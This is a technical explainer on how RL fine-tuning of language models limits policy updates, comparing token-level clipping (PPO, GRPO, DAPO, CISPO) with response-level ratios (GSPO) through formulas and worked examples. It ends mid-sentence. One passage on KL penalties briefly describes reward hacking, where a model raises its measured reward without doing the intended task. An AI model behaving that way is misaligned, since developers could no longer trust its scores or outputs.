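# At what granularity should policy updates be constrained when language models are fine-tuned with reinforcement learning?

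## How reinforcement fine-tuning changes a model, and what a constraint on an update measures

Reinforcement fine-tuning is a stage of language model training in which the model generates answers, a scoring rule grades them, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make highly graded answers more probable. It usually follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a large corpus. Developers use reinforcement fine-tuning to improve mathematical reasoning, programming and the use of software tools, and to fit a model's answers to people's preferences.

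A language model generates text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. The prompt and the tokens generated so far form the prefix. For each prefix, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws the next token from that distribution. In reinforcement learning, this mapping from prefixes to probabilities is called a policy. The full text that the model generates for one prompt is a response, or sequence.

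A language model uses the same weights for every prefix, so an update that raises the probability of one answer shifts many other probabilities too. Nearly every training method therefore limits how far the policy may move, but researchers disagree about how to measure that movement. Possible measures include the change in the probability of a single token, a stretch of the response or the whole response, the change in the full next-token distribution, and the distance from an earlier model.

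### The training loop

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes in detail how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model named DeepSeek-R1-Zero. For each question in mathematics, programming or logic, the current model generated 16 responses. Each response could be up to 32,768 tokens long, and up to 65,536 later in training. A program then scored each response by comparing the final answer with the known solution or running the code on test cases, and added a reward for following the required format. Each response therefore received a single number, however much reasoning came before the answer.

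A raw score does not tell the optimiser whether a response was good for that question. DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, therefore compares each reward *R* with the others in its group. The outcome is the advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_{16})}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_{16})}$$

Suppose that 4 of the 16 responses are correct and earn 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25, and each correct response has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, the rewards do not differ and the model learns nothing from the question.

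The optimiser raises the log-probability of a response with a positive advantage and lowers that of a response with a negative one, in proportion to the advantage. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its log-probability is a sum:

$$\log \pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the response, *T* its length in tokens and π the policy. Every token in the response carries the same advantage, so when a correct answer contains a pointless detour, the update reinforces the detour too. The blog post *Sequence-level vs. Token-level Importance Sampling in RL for LLMs* explains that treating the response as one large action or as many small ones gives the same gradient, as long as each response is newly sampled from the current model.

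That equivalence no longer holds once the model changes between generation and training. DeepSeek's researchers generated 8,192 responses at a time, split them at random into 16 mini-batches of 512, and made one update with each. By the last mini-batch, the model had been updated 15 times since generating the text it was learning from.

### Why the data become off-policy

The rollout policy is the version of the model that generated the responses. Training is off-policy when it differs from the version being trained. The oldest cause is reusing a batch, as DeepSeek did. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* that the time a round of generation takes depends on the length of the responses, so engineers with more computing power generate a larger batch and divide it among several updates.

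Asynchronous generation is now a larger cause. Many recent systems train models as agents, which work through a task over many turns using a terminal, a web browser or another environment. Generation takes up most of the running time. In a software-engineering experiment in *PEARL* (2026), it took 81.8% of the time even with four times as many processors as training. A few tasks also take far longer than the rest, and the training processors would sit idle if they waited for the slowest. Developers therefore run generation and training at the same time on separate processors, and let the copy of the model that generates text fall somewhat behind the one being trained.

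The system in *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) loads new weights while responses are still being generated, so one response can contain tokens from several versions of the model. It records which version produced each token and limits how old the tokens may be. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection describes generating 100 million responses over four weeks with a fully asynchronous system. On average, the sampled tokens came from a policy five versions behind the one being trained.

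The number of updates since the rollout policy was current is only a rough guide to how much the policy has changed, because five tiny updates may move a model less than one large one. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) therefore separates this number, the policy lag, from policy drift, the distance between the token distributions of the rollout policy and the current policy. A constraint on policy movement limits the drift, although many systems also cap the lag.

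Even with identical weights, the two policies can assign slightly different probabilities because generation software and training software use different numerical routines, often at different precision. This difference is called the training-inference mismatch. It tends to be larger in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of their many sub-networks, because a small rounding difference can change which sub-networks are used. Reflection records the route each token took during generation and replays it in training. After this and a similar correction for sampling, it reported a remaining mismatch of about 0.000087 nats (natural-logarithm units).

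The average difference in token probabilities can be small even when a few tokens differ greatly. In the training runs behind *LongCat-Next* (2026), the generation software could give a single token a probability above 0.4 while the training software gave it only 0.01, even though the probabilities of the other tokens in the same response differed by about 0.001. The researchers found that one or a handful of such tokens often caused training to collapse.

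Zheng and colleagues write the total change in a token's probability as the product of two factors, one for numerical mismatch and one for outdated weights. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured the logarithm of each factor by running the training software a second time, at the weights that had generated the response. In their runs, the numerical part stayed roughly constant while the part from outdated weights grew as updates accumulated. The models were small (0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters) and the runs lasted only 40 steps, so it is less certain that the numerical part would stay constant over a long run. The growth of the outdated-weights part follows from its definition, since the trainer's own updates produce it.

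### Ratios for a token and for a response

The simplest measure of movement looks at the token that the model actually generated. Let π be the updated policy, μ the rollout policy and *s<sub>t</sub>* the prefix before token *y<sub>t</sub>*. The token's probability ratio, also called its importance ratio, divides its new probability by its old one:

$$r_t=\dfrac{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(y_t\mid s_t)}$$

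A ratio of 1 means no change, and a ratio of 2 means the token has become twice as probable. The denominator should be the token's probability in the generation software when it was sampled. *FlashREINFORCE* stores that number with the response, because recalculating it later in the training software may not give the same value.

The ratio also serves as a correction. Statisticians who want an average under one distribution, but have samples from another, weight each sample by the ratio of its two probabilities. They call this importance sampling. A response that the updated policy would generate twice as often as the rollout policy then counts double. For a whole response the exact weight is the product of the token ratios:

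$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}=\prod_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

The product is exact on average, but its variance grows exponentially with response length, as *Sequence-level vs. Token-level Importance Sampling in RL for LLMs* explains. In any given batch, a few responses with enormous weights can outweigh all the others and make the estimate useless. Most methods instead weight each token by its own ratio. This keeps the variance low but introduces bias, because the ratio corrects only the choice of the next token. The prefixes still come from the old policy, and so does the estimate of how well the response will turn out after that token.

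Zheng and colleagues show when the substitution is harmless. If each ratio is 1 plus a small number δ<sub>t</sub>, then

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1+\delta_t)\approx 1+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t$$

The approximation drops the products of two or more δs, and a long response has many of them. With ten tokens at a ratio of 1.01, the product is 1.105 and the approximation gives 1.10. With a thousand such tokens, the product is about 21,000 and the approximation gives 11. Small changes at every token therefore don't guarantee that the token view and the response view agree.

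A compromise takes the geometric mean of the token ratios:

$$\left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right)^{1/T}=\exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log r_t\right)$$

This length-normalised ratio, which the algorithm GSPO uses, stays in a manageable range however long the response is. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that it is no longer the exact weight and is still a biased correction. It also discards information about length. *ReSPO* (2026) shows that a short and a long response with the same average log-ratio get the same value, although their total changes in probability differ exponentially. For example, the ten-token and thousand-token responses above both have a geometric mean of 1.01.

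### Distances between distributions

A ratio describes only the token that the model happened to draw. To measure how the policy has changed at a prefix, one has to compare the probabilities of all possible next tokens. The total variation distance adds up the absolute differences over the vocabulary and halves the sum:

$$D_{\text{TV}}(s_t)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{v}\bigl|\pi(v\mid s_t)-\mu(v\mid s_t)\bigr|$$

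Total variation distance equals the amount of probability that moved from some tokens to others. It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no token in common. If one token loses 0.19 of probability, other tokens must gain it, so the distance is at least 0.19.

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that the total variation distance is half the average of |*r<sub>t</sub>* − 1| over tokens drawn from the rollout policy. The ratio of one sampled token is therefore a noisy, single-sample estimate of the change at that prefix. A rare token can have a huge ratio and still contribute little to the average, because the rollout policy seldom draws it.

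The other common distance is the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence), the expected log-ratio:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\mu\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_{v}\mu(v\mid s_t)\log\frac{\mu(v\mid s_t)}{\pi(v\mid s_t)}$$

The KL divergence is zero for identical distributions and has no upper limit. Exchanging μ and π generally changes its value. Its most useful property for language models is that the divergence between two policies over a whole response equals the expected sum of the divergences at each token, with prefixes drawn from the policy that comes first. Pinsker's inequality states that the square of the total variation distance is at most half the KL divergence, so a KL divergence of 0.0001 at a prefix allows at most about 0.007 of the probability to move.

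An average over prefixes can be small even when the change at one prefix is large. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove this with an example in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*. If two policies have a KL divergence of 1 at one prefix, which occurs with probability *p*, and agree everywhere else, the divergence over the response is *p*. This can be arbitrarily close to zero, while the maximum remains 1. The effect of a constraint therefore depends on both the unit it covers and whether it limits the average or the worst case.

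### Limits on a step and limits on a run

Every measure so far compares the updated policy with the rollout policy. Limiting that distance helps keep the data usable, because responses from a policy that differs too much from the current one are a poor guide to what the current one would do. When the developers generate a new batch, they use a more recent rollout policy, and the limit then applies to the distance from that policy.

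Limiting the size of each update does not keep the model near its starting point. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.001 at some prefix and each update raises it by 1%. After 400 updates, its probability is about 0.054, more than fifty times its original value.

To limit change over the whole run, developers compare the model with a reference policy, a fixed earlier model that is usually the one from before reinforcement learning. They commonly subtract from the objective a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the reference. Unlike a step limit, this penalty is meant to curb reward exploitation, or reward hacking, in which the model raises its measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. It is also meant to curb drift, meaning changes in behaviour that the reward did not encourage.

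DeepSeek used both in one objective, with a limit on the ratio to the rollout policy and a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001. It replaced the reference model with the latest version of the trained model every 400 steps of a 10,400-step run. Such a penalty discourages movement within each 400-step stretch but lets the distance from the original model keep growing, so knowing that a run used a reference term is not enough to determine how closely it was held to its starting model.

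Methods also differ in how they enforce a limit. A penalty discourages movement without forbidding it. Clipping and masking remove the gradient of a token or response whose change exceeds a threshold, so it no longer contributes to the weight update. Neither clipping nor masking reverses a change that has already happened, and updates from other tokens can still change the probability of a token that lost its gradient.

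### The classical trust-region result

The theory behind limiting the size of a policy update comes from work on robotics and games. In *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO), Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) asked how large an update could be and still be sure to improve the policy. They tested their method on Atari games and on simulated robots that learned to swim, hop and walk.

The true performance of a new policy is hard to calculate from old data because the new policy will encounter different situations. Schulman and colleagues used a surrogate, which evaluates the new policy's choices in the situations that the old policy visited. At the starting point, the surrogate has the same value and gradient as the true performance. A sufficiently small step that improves one must therefore improve the other, but this does not determine how small the step must be.

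By their theorem, the true performance is at least the surrogate minus a penalty, which grows with the square of the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any situation. The trust region is the set of policies close enough to the old one for the surrogate to be reliable.

The original theorem discounts rewards that lie far in the future, and its penalty becomes infinite without the discount. Language models normally receive one undiscounted reward at the end, so Qi and colleagues derived a version for a response of at most *T* tokens:

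$$J(\pi)-J(\mu)\;\geq\;L(\pi)-2\,\xi\,T(T-1)\left(D_{\text{TV}}^{\max}\right)^2$$

*J* is the expected reward of a policy, *L* is the improvement according to the surrogate, and ξ is the largest possible absolute reward. The last factor is the square of the largest total variation distance at any prefix.

The factor *T*(*T* − 1) arises because changes accumulate over a response. The surrogate's possible error at each token depends on how much the policy has changed there and on how far the prefix departs from what the old policy would have generated. A prefix of *t* − 1 tokens has had *t* − 1 chances to diverge, so the possible error grows along the response. The total is roughly proportional to the square of the response's length, so doubling the length makes the possible error about four times as large.

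The guarantee becomes useless at the response lengths that reasoning models reach. Li, Liu and colleagues considered a response of 4,096 tokens with a maximum KL divergence of 0.0001 per token. The classical bound on the error is then about 1,677, for a reward that cannot exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 1 would require a maximum divergence of about 0.00000006 per token. They also derived tighter bounds, and the best is 8.2 when the divergence over the whole response is 0.01, which is much lower but still several times the maximum reward.

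These are worst-case figures, and an actual update may do far better, so they do not show that long responses make training fail. They do mean that practitioners have to find a workable threshold by experiment, because the theorem does not provide one. Schulman and colleagues had the same problem in 2015. The penalty in their theorem would have forced them to take tiny steps, and limiting the KL divergence in every possible situation would have required too many constraints, so they limited the average KL divergence and chose the threshold themselves.

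### Three updates to a 1,000-token response

The numerical examples below show how much the choice of measure matters. Each involves one update and one response of 1,000 tokens. The probabilities in Examples 2 and 3 come from Qi and colleagues.

In Example 1 the advantage is positive and every token becomes more probable, with a ratio of 1.01. In Example 2 the advantage is also positive, but one token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. In Example 3 the advantage is negative and one token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. The other 999 tokens in each of Examples 2 and 3 keep their probabilities.

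| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage | positive | positive | negative |
| Tokens that change | all 1,000 | one | one |
| Ratio of a changed token | 1.01 | 100 | 0.808 |
| Product over the response | about 21,000 | 100 | 0.808 |
| Geometric mean | 1.01 | about 1.0046 | about 0.9998 |
| Probability moved at a changed token | less than 0.01 | about 0.01 | 0.19 |

The last row counts only the change in the generated token's probability, and the total variation distance at that position is at least as large. In Example 1 the exact change depends on the token's starting probability, so a token that starts at 0.5 gains 0.005, while one that starts at 0.001 gains only 0.00001.

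Example 2 is by far the largest update by the ratio of a single token. Example 1 is the largest by both the product and the geometric mean, and Example 3 is the largest by the probability moved at one position.

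## The case for limiting each token separately

The most common constraint in reinforcement fine-tuning applies to each token separately. For every token, the training software compares the probability ratio with a fixed range, such as 0.8 to 1.2. Once an update has pushed the ratio past the end of the range, that token stops contributing to further updates on the same batch. *BandPO* (2026) describes this ratio clipping as the dominant approach in training language models after pretraining. Clipping takes little compute because it needs only the old and new probabilities of each token the model generated.

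### PPO's clipped objective

The rule comes from proximal policy optimization (PPO). Schulman, Wolski and colleagues tested PPO on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). They wanted the reliability of TRPO without its complicated constrained optimisation. They also wanted to update the policy several times on each batch of data, which often led to destructively large policy changes without a limit.

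For one token with ratio *r<sub>t</sub>* and advantage *A<sub>t</sub>*, PPO maximises

$$\min\bigl(r_tA_t,\ \text{clip}(r_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\bigr)$$

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range. With the usual ε of 0.2, the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2. Outside it, the clipped term is a constant, so a token has no gradient whenever the minimum selects that term. The sign of the advantage determines when this happens:

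| | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | keeps the gradient | keeps the gradient | removes the gradient |
| Negative advantage | removes the gradient | keeps the gradient | keeps the gradient |

Suppose a token has an advantage of 1, so training should make it more probable. At a ratio of 1.3, the unclipped term is 1.3 and the clipped term is 1.2. The minimum is the constant 1.2, so raising the probability further doesn't increase the objective. At a ratio of 0.7, which can result from updates to other tokens, the terms are 0.7 and 0.8. The minimum is the unclipped 0.7, so the gradient still pushes the probability back up.

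With an advantage of −1, the cases reverse. At a ratio of 0.7, the unclipped term is −0.7 and the clipped term is −0.8. The minimum is the clipped term, which is constant, so the gradient stops lowering the token's probability. At a ratio of 1.3, the token has become more probable although it did worse than the baseline. The terms are −1.3 and −1.2, so the minimum is the unclipped term and the gradient continues to lower the token's probability.

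PPO therefore ignores a change in the ratio only when the change would improve the objective. Schulman and colleagues call the clipped objective a pessimistic bound because it never exceeds the unclipped one.

"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" compared clipping with other limits on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs on each. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, clipping averaged 0.82 with an ε of 0.2, 0.76 with 0.1 and 0.70 with 0.3. The best KL penalty scored 0.74, and training without any limit scored −0.39. These results are good evidence that reusing data requires some limit. They are of little use for choosing the range for a language model, since the policies were networks with two hidden layers of 64 units.

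Clipping also limits the size of an update only loosely. It removes the gradient only after a token's ratio has left the allowed range, so one large step can move the ratio from 1.1 to well beyond 1.2. When the data are fresh and the numerical mismatch is negligible, every ratio equals 1 and clipping removes nothing. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) points out that ratio clipping therefore provides no constraint in fully on-policy training, where each batch is used for only one update.

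### GRPO and the shared advantage

PPO normally estimates a separate advantage for each token with a value model, a second network that predicts the eventual reward from each prefix. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, gives two reasons for removing the value model. It is typically about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train accurately at every token when only the last token receives a score.

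GRPO keeps PPO's clip for each token, but all the tokens in a response share one advantage, so the update pushes their probabilities in the same direction. The clip can stop a token's update only at the upper end of the range if the response beat its group's average, and only at the lower end if it fell below the average.

In the original GRPO run, DeepSeek's researchers made one update after each round of generation, so clipping had essentially no effect. Clipping matters in later runs that split a large batch across many updates.

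Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, write the gradient for one token in a form that separates the clip from the importance weight:

$$A\; r_t\; M_t\; \nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid s_t)$$

The mask *M<sub>t</sub>* is 0 in the two cases where PPO removes the gradient and 1 otherwise. The factor *r<sub>t</sub>* corrects for using old data, and *M<sub>t</sub>* limits how far the policy moves.

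Yao and colleagues tested which factor matters by training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics. Removing the weight but keeping the mask made almost no difference, but training collapsed when they removed both. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* reports a matching result from 300-step runs, in which training stayed stable without the correction but became unstable when the researchers kept the correction and removed the clip.

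The weight probably matters little in these settings because most tokens that the mask keeps have ratios between 0.8 and 1.2, so the weight changes their gradients by at most a fifth. It can matter more when the generation and training software compute very different probabilities for the same tokens. Zheng and colleagues found that omitting the correction for that mismatch caused training to collapse rapidly.

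Token clipping seems to need some boundary, but not a tight one. When Yao and colleagues widened the usual range to 0.4 to 3, the model learned faster and remained stable in every setting except one, in which all the data came from the initial model.

### DAPO and CISPO

Limiting the ratio limits proportional change, which affects rare tokens most. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports this problem in early runs with PPO and GRPO. The policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens, fell quickly. For some questions, the sampled responses became nearly identical, which left the model with few alternatives to learn from.

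They traced part of the problem to the upper limit of the clipping range. With an ε of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise to only 0.012 before the clip removes its gradient. For a token at 0.9, the limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach, so the clip never stops it from rising. Tokens that hit the upper limit in their runs had an average probability below 0.2, which is consistent with this explanation.

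DAPO sets the two ends of the range separately, 0.2 below 1 and 0.28 above it, which gives a range of 0.8 to 1.28. It leaves the lower end unchanged because lowering it would let updates push tokens towards zero probability, and the model would stop sampling them. Raising the upper end lets the token at 0.01 reach 0.0128 in one batch instead of 0.012, and this small difference compounds over successive batches. A token that reached the limit in ten batches in a row would become about 6 times as probable under the old limit and about 12 times as probable under the new one. DAPO reports that the higher limit raised entropy and produced more varied responses, along with a small gain in accuracy.

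The Chinese company MiniMax had similar trouble when training a model with 456 billion parameters. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that GRPO failed to encourage long chains of reasoning, and identifies clipping as the main cause. Words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck" often mark the point where a model reconsiders its approach. The base model gave these words low probabilities, so their ratios rose sharply in the first update on a batch, and clipping then excluded them from later updates on that batch. MiniMax made 16 rounds of updates per batch, and found DAPO's higher limit less effective in that setting.

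Its replacement, CISPO, limits the weight of a token without removing the token. The objective for one token is

$$\text{sg}\bigl(\min(r_t,\,r_{\max})\bigr)\;A\;\log\pi(y_t\mid s_t)$$

The stop-gradient operator, sg, makes the optimiser treat the capped ratio as a constant, so the gradient flows only through the log-probability. MiniMax tuned the upper cap and set no effective lower limit. If the cap is 2 and a "Wait" token with a positive advantage has a ratio of 5, CISPO multiplies its gradient by 2, while PPO removes it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that every token still receives a signal in proportion to its advantage, and the weight only scales that signal.

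DAPO keeps a boundary on policy movement but shifts it. CISPO caps how strongly a token can influence each update, but the token's probability can keep rising through all 16 updates, and *MiniMax-M1* describes the method as abandoning the trust region. The cap also slightly biases the gradient, which MiniMax accepts in order to preserve the contribution of rare tokens.

MiniMax reports that CISPO matched DAPO's accuracy in half the training steps, and *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes the company's continued use of it. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) cites a comparison by Khatri and colleagues in which CISPO reached the best eventual performance among recent algorithms. Zheng and colleagues are more sceptical because their own algorithm became unstable off-policy when they removed its clip, but they did not train with CISPO, so this evidence is indirect.

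### The token objective as a first-order approximation

The obvious objection to all these methods is that the reward belongs to the whole response, so it is unclear why an algorithm should weight and limit its tokens separately. Zheng and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, give the best answer by showing that the token-level objective approximates the response-level one when the policy has changed little.

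The exact objective multiplies each reward by the ratio for the whole response. The token-level objective replaces that product with a sum:

$$J_{\text{response}}=\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[R\prod_{t=1}^{T}r_t\right],\qquad J_{\text{token}}=\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[R\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\right]$$

When each ratio is 1 plus a small enough δ<sub>t</sub>, the product of the ratios is close to 1 + Σδ<sub>t</sub>. Their sum is *T* + Σδ<sub>t</sub>, which differs from this approximation by *T* − 1, a number that does not depend on the updated policy. The two objectives therefore have the same gradient to first order, so a small step that improves the token objective also improves the expected reward of whole responses.

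The token clip limits the δs, and while they remain small, the optimiser can use stable token weights instead of a product with very high variance. The clip also discards very little data, because a token with an extreme ratio loses its gradient while the rest of the response still contributes.

Zheng and colleagues argue that the approximation holds only when the numerical mismatch between generation and training is small and the rollout policy is not too outdated. Their algorithm, MiniRL, handles these conditions separately. It decides whether to clip a token using a ratio computed entirely in the training software, which reflects only the updates made since generation. The importance weight, which MiniRL caps at 5, also includes the numerical mismatch.

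The derivation also excludes GRPO's usual step of dividing the sum over each response by the response's length. With this step, each token in a correct answer of 10,000 tokens counts a tenth as much as a token in an equally successful answer of 1,000. The response-level objective has no such division, so the gradients no longer match even when every δ is tiny. DAPO instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group, which gives tokens in long and short responses to the same question equal weight. CISPO normalises in the same way, and Zheng and colleagues still count this as a departure from the approximation.

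How small the changes must be depends on the length of the response and on whether the changes reinforce or cancel one another. The following cases all have 1,000 tokens:

| Token ratios | Exact product | First-order approximation |
|---|---|---|
| All 1.0001 | 1.105 | 1.1 |
| Half 1.01 and half 0.99 | 0.951 | 1 |
| All 1.01 (Example 1) | about 21,000 | 11 |

The approximation works well in the first two cases. It fails in Example 1 because the changes at individual tokens all point the same way, even though they are no larger than in the mixed case. GRPO's shared advantage makes this pattern more likely because it tends to raise the probability of every token in a successful response, although updates from other responses can offset some of the movement.

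*Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) bounds the difference between the two gradients for a single response:

$$\|g_{\text{response}}-g_{\text{token}}\|\;\leq\;|A|\,\bigl(e^{D}-1\bigr)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid s_t)\|,\qquad D=\sum_{t=1}^{T}|\log r_t|$$

The factor *e<sup>D</sup>* − 1 is about 0.105 when all the ratios are 1.0001 and about 21,000 in Example 1. It is about 22,000 in the mixed case, even though the exact product there is close to 1, because *D* is a sum of absolute values, so terms of opposite sign do not cancel. The approximation is therefore always good when *D* is small, but it may also be good when *D* is large.

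The clip does not guarantee a small *D*. A range of 0.8 to 1.2 allows every token in a 1,000-token response to have a ratio of 1.2, and the product would then be about 10<sup>79</sup>. The approximation justifies token-level training when the policy moves very little, but the usual clip range is far too wide to ensure that in a long response. Keeping *D* small therefore depends mostly on small learning rates, few updates per batch and cancellation between tokens.

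Even if the approximation fails, that alone is not a reason to use the exact response weight. In Example 1, the exact gradient multiplies every token's contribution by 21,000, while the token-level gradient multiplies it by 1.01. Since all the tokens have the same ratio, the two gradients for this response point in the same direction but differ in how much the response counts relative to others in the batch. With the exact weight, this response could outweigh all the others, and the update would depend on one sample.

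*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows which information the token objective loses. In the exact expression for the change in expected reward, each token contributes

$$R\,(r_t-1)\prod_{j=t+1}^{T}r_j$$

The token objective sets the last product to 1, as if the update had not changed the probability of the text that follows. If a token's ratio is 1.1 and the rest of the response has become twice as probable, the exact contribution is 0.2*R*, but the token objective gives 0.1*R*. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proves a related result for agents that act over several turns. Under the same KL limits, the paper's guarantee of improvement is weaker for a token-level objective than for one that treats each turn as a unit, because the token-level objective evaluates tokens at prefixes from the old policy.

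### Negative advantages and dual clipping

A more practical objection is that when a token has a negative advantage and a very large ratio, PPO keeps its gradient and sets no upper limit on its weight. The large weight is useful when the optimiser has made a bad token more probable, because it pushes the probability back down, but it is harmful when the ratio is large for another reason, such as a numerical error.

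Li and colleagues raise this objection in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*. If the generation software gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the training software gives it 0.9, the ratio is 900. In a wrong response with an advantage of −0.6, that token contributes −540 to the objective, while a token with a ratio of 1 contributes −0.6, so a single numerical discrepancy can dominate the update. The paper's illustration reverses the two probabilities, but a fall from 0.9 to 0.001 would give a ratio of about 0.001, not 900.

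GRPO is more exposed to this than PPO. *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (2026) explains that PPO's value model, when accurate, seldom assigns a large negative advantage to a useful token. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so it lowers the probability of correct reasoning steps when the response fails.

The standard reply is dual clipping, which predates its use in language models. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a system at Tencent to play the battle game *Honor of Kings*. Their training data came from many versions of the policy, some very different from the current one, and the resulting ratios could be huge. For tokens, or in their case game actions, with a negative advantage, they added a floor to PPO's objective:

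$$\max\Bigl(\min\bigl(r_tA_t,\ \text{clip}(r_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\bigr),\ c\,A_t\Bigr)$$

They set ε to 0.2 and *c* to 3. In the example above, the floor is 3 × −0.6 = −1.8, so the token contributes −1.8 instead of −540. Because that value is constant, the token has no gradient. With these settings, a negative-advantage token keeps its gradient only while its ratio is between 0.8 and 3.

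The Tencent system won 2,096 of 2,100 public matches, but Ye and colleagues did not report a comparison with and without dual clipping, so its contribution is unknown. Researchers later adopted the rule for language models. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) includes it in a training method for reasoning, and *AsyncWebRL* (2026) uses it for agents that operate web pages, where a rare token with an exploding ratio could otherwise dominate the loss.

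When the large ratio is genuine, dual clipping removes a useful correction. If updates have made a bad token four times as probable, that response no longer helps to push it back down. CISPO and MiniRL compromise by capping the weight. With MiniRL's cap of 5, the token in the earlier example would keep a downward push five times as strong as normal, instead of 900 times or none. Both remedies work on individual tokens, so the unbounded term is a defect of PPO's formula and not of token-level limits in general. Li and colleagues conclude more broadly that one such token makes the whole response unreliable.

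### The three examples under a token clip

A token clip with a range of 0.8 to 1.2 keeps every gradient in Example 1, because all 1,000 ratios are 1.01. It does not measure how much the probability of the whole response has changed.

In Example 2, the clip removes the gradient of the one token whose ratio is 100 and keeps the gradients of the other 999. DAPO's upper limit of 1.28 and the much wider range that Yao and colleagues tested give the same result. CISPO instead keeps the token and caps its weight.

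In Example 3, the token's ratio is 0.808, just above the lower limit, so the clip keeps it along with the rest of the response. The clip therefore accepts a change of 0.19 in probability but rejects one of about 0.01. Qi and colleagues regard this as a structural flaw in ratio clipping. Dual clipping has no effect in any of the three examples, because the only token that changed under a negative advantage became less probable.

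## The case for limiting the whole response

In most reasoning tasks the reward is assigned to the whole response, but PPO, GRPO and their variants decide token by token which gradients to keep. In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (GSPO), Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba attributed the collapse of large training runs to this mismatch and proposed making one decision per response. They used the method to train the Qwen3 models. Developers still build on GSPO. For example, *Glasseek* (2026), a training recipe for agents that search the web, uses it as the base objective.

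### One ratio for each response

Zheng and colleagues start from the principle that an importance weight corrects for data from the wrong distribution only when averaged over many samples. GRPO draws one token at each prefix, so they argue that the token's ratio adds noise without correcting the mismatch, and that this noise accumulates over a long response. They conclude that the unit an algorithm optimises should match the unit that receives the reward.

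Their premise is too strong, because a batch contains many prefixes with one sampled token each, and importance sampling can average over all of them. *FlashREINFORCE* proves that the token-weighted gradient equals, on average, the gradient of the surrogate from trust-region theory. A better argument for a response-level ratio is that token ratios leave the prefixes uncorrected, but this supports only the exact ratio, which is the product of all the token ratios.

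GSPO uses the geometric mean of the token ratios instead, and clips it as PPO clips a token's ratio:

$$\min\bigl(\bar r A,\ \text{clip}(\bar r,\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A\bigr),\qquad \bar r=\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/T}$$

The exponent 1/*T* lets one clipping range serve responses of every length.

As in PPO, the sign of the advantage determines which limit applies, but all the tokens in a response now lose their gradients together.

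Apart from clipping, GSPO and GRPO differ in how they weight the tokens of a response:

$$g_{\text{GRPO}}=\frac{A}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\,\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid s_t),\qquad g_{\text{GSPO}}=\frac{A}{T}\,\bar r\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid s_t)$$

Suppose one token in a failed response of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 50 and the others have a ratio of 1. GRPO gives that token 50 times the weight of the others, while GSPO gives every token a weight of 1.004. GSPO therefore avoids the very large weights on negative-advantage tokens that led researchers to add dual clipping to PPO.

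GSPO discards little information about credit by using a single ratio for each response, although *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) objects that a single ratio obscures which tokens deserve credit. A token's ratio measures how much its probability has changed since generation, which is a poor indicator of whether the token helped. GRPO also gives all the tokens in a response the same advantage.

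For tasks with several turns, where developers may want different advantages within a response, Zheng and colleagues provide a variant called GSPO-token. It replaces the ratio at each token with

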